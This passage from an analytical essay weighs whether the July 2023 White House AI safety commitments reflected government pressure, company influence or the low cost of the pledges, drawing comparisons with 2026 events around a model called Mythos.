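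The events of 2026 suggest that the Biden administration had more potential power than its officials admitted. The Commerce Department already ran export controls in 2023, and its secretary, Raimondo, attended the May meeting. When the commitments were announced, the Times expected limits on the export of language models. The companies may have had this in mind, though no source reports that anyone raised it with them. Using such controls to withdraw a chatbot from the American public would also have been a far more drastic step before a model like Mythos existed.

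The comparison with 2026 cannot fill the gaps in the 2023 record. Three companies edited a draft together in 2026, but they may not have done so in 2023. Trump and Biden had different aims, the 2026 models were much more dangerous, and a month of access to an unreleased model is a greater concession than most of the July 2023 pledges.

### Which facts each account explains

Pressure best explains why the talks happened when they did. Seven competitors accepted one text within 78 days because the White House brought them together and wanted a result. Pressure is a poor explanation of the terms, though, because officials with a strong threat could have insisted on deadlines or on the openness about training data that Neuberger requested, and they got neither.

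The companies' influence better explains those omissions, the scope clause, and each company's freedom to choose its own testers. Microsoft and Anthropic had proposed more than the pledges contain, so the companies did not necessarily share a plan, and the least willing company probably mattered more than the most influential one. The detailed list of dangers in the red-teaming pledge also does not fit well with the idea that the companies wrote whatever suited them.

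The commitments required little of the companies, and this explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It accounts for how quickly they agreed, the lack of any known refusal or threat, the later signatures of companies as different as Palantir and Apple, and Inflection's ability to accept the same terms as OpenAI. It does not explain why the companies, which could have made these promises together at any time, did so only after the White House asked.

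Officials most likely used their standing to start the talks but could include only terms the companies would accept. The case that the government pressed the companies would be much stronger if an email tied a refusal to an investigation or a federal contract. A draft showing that a company had struck out a tougher clause would strengthen the case that the companies wrote their own rules just as much.
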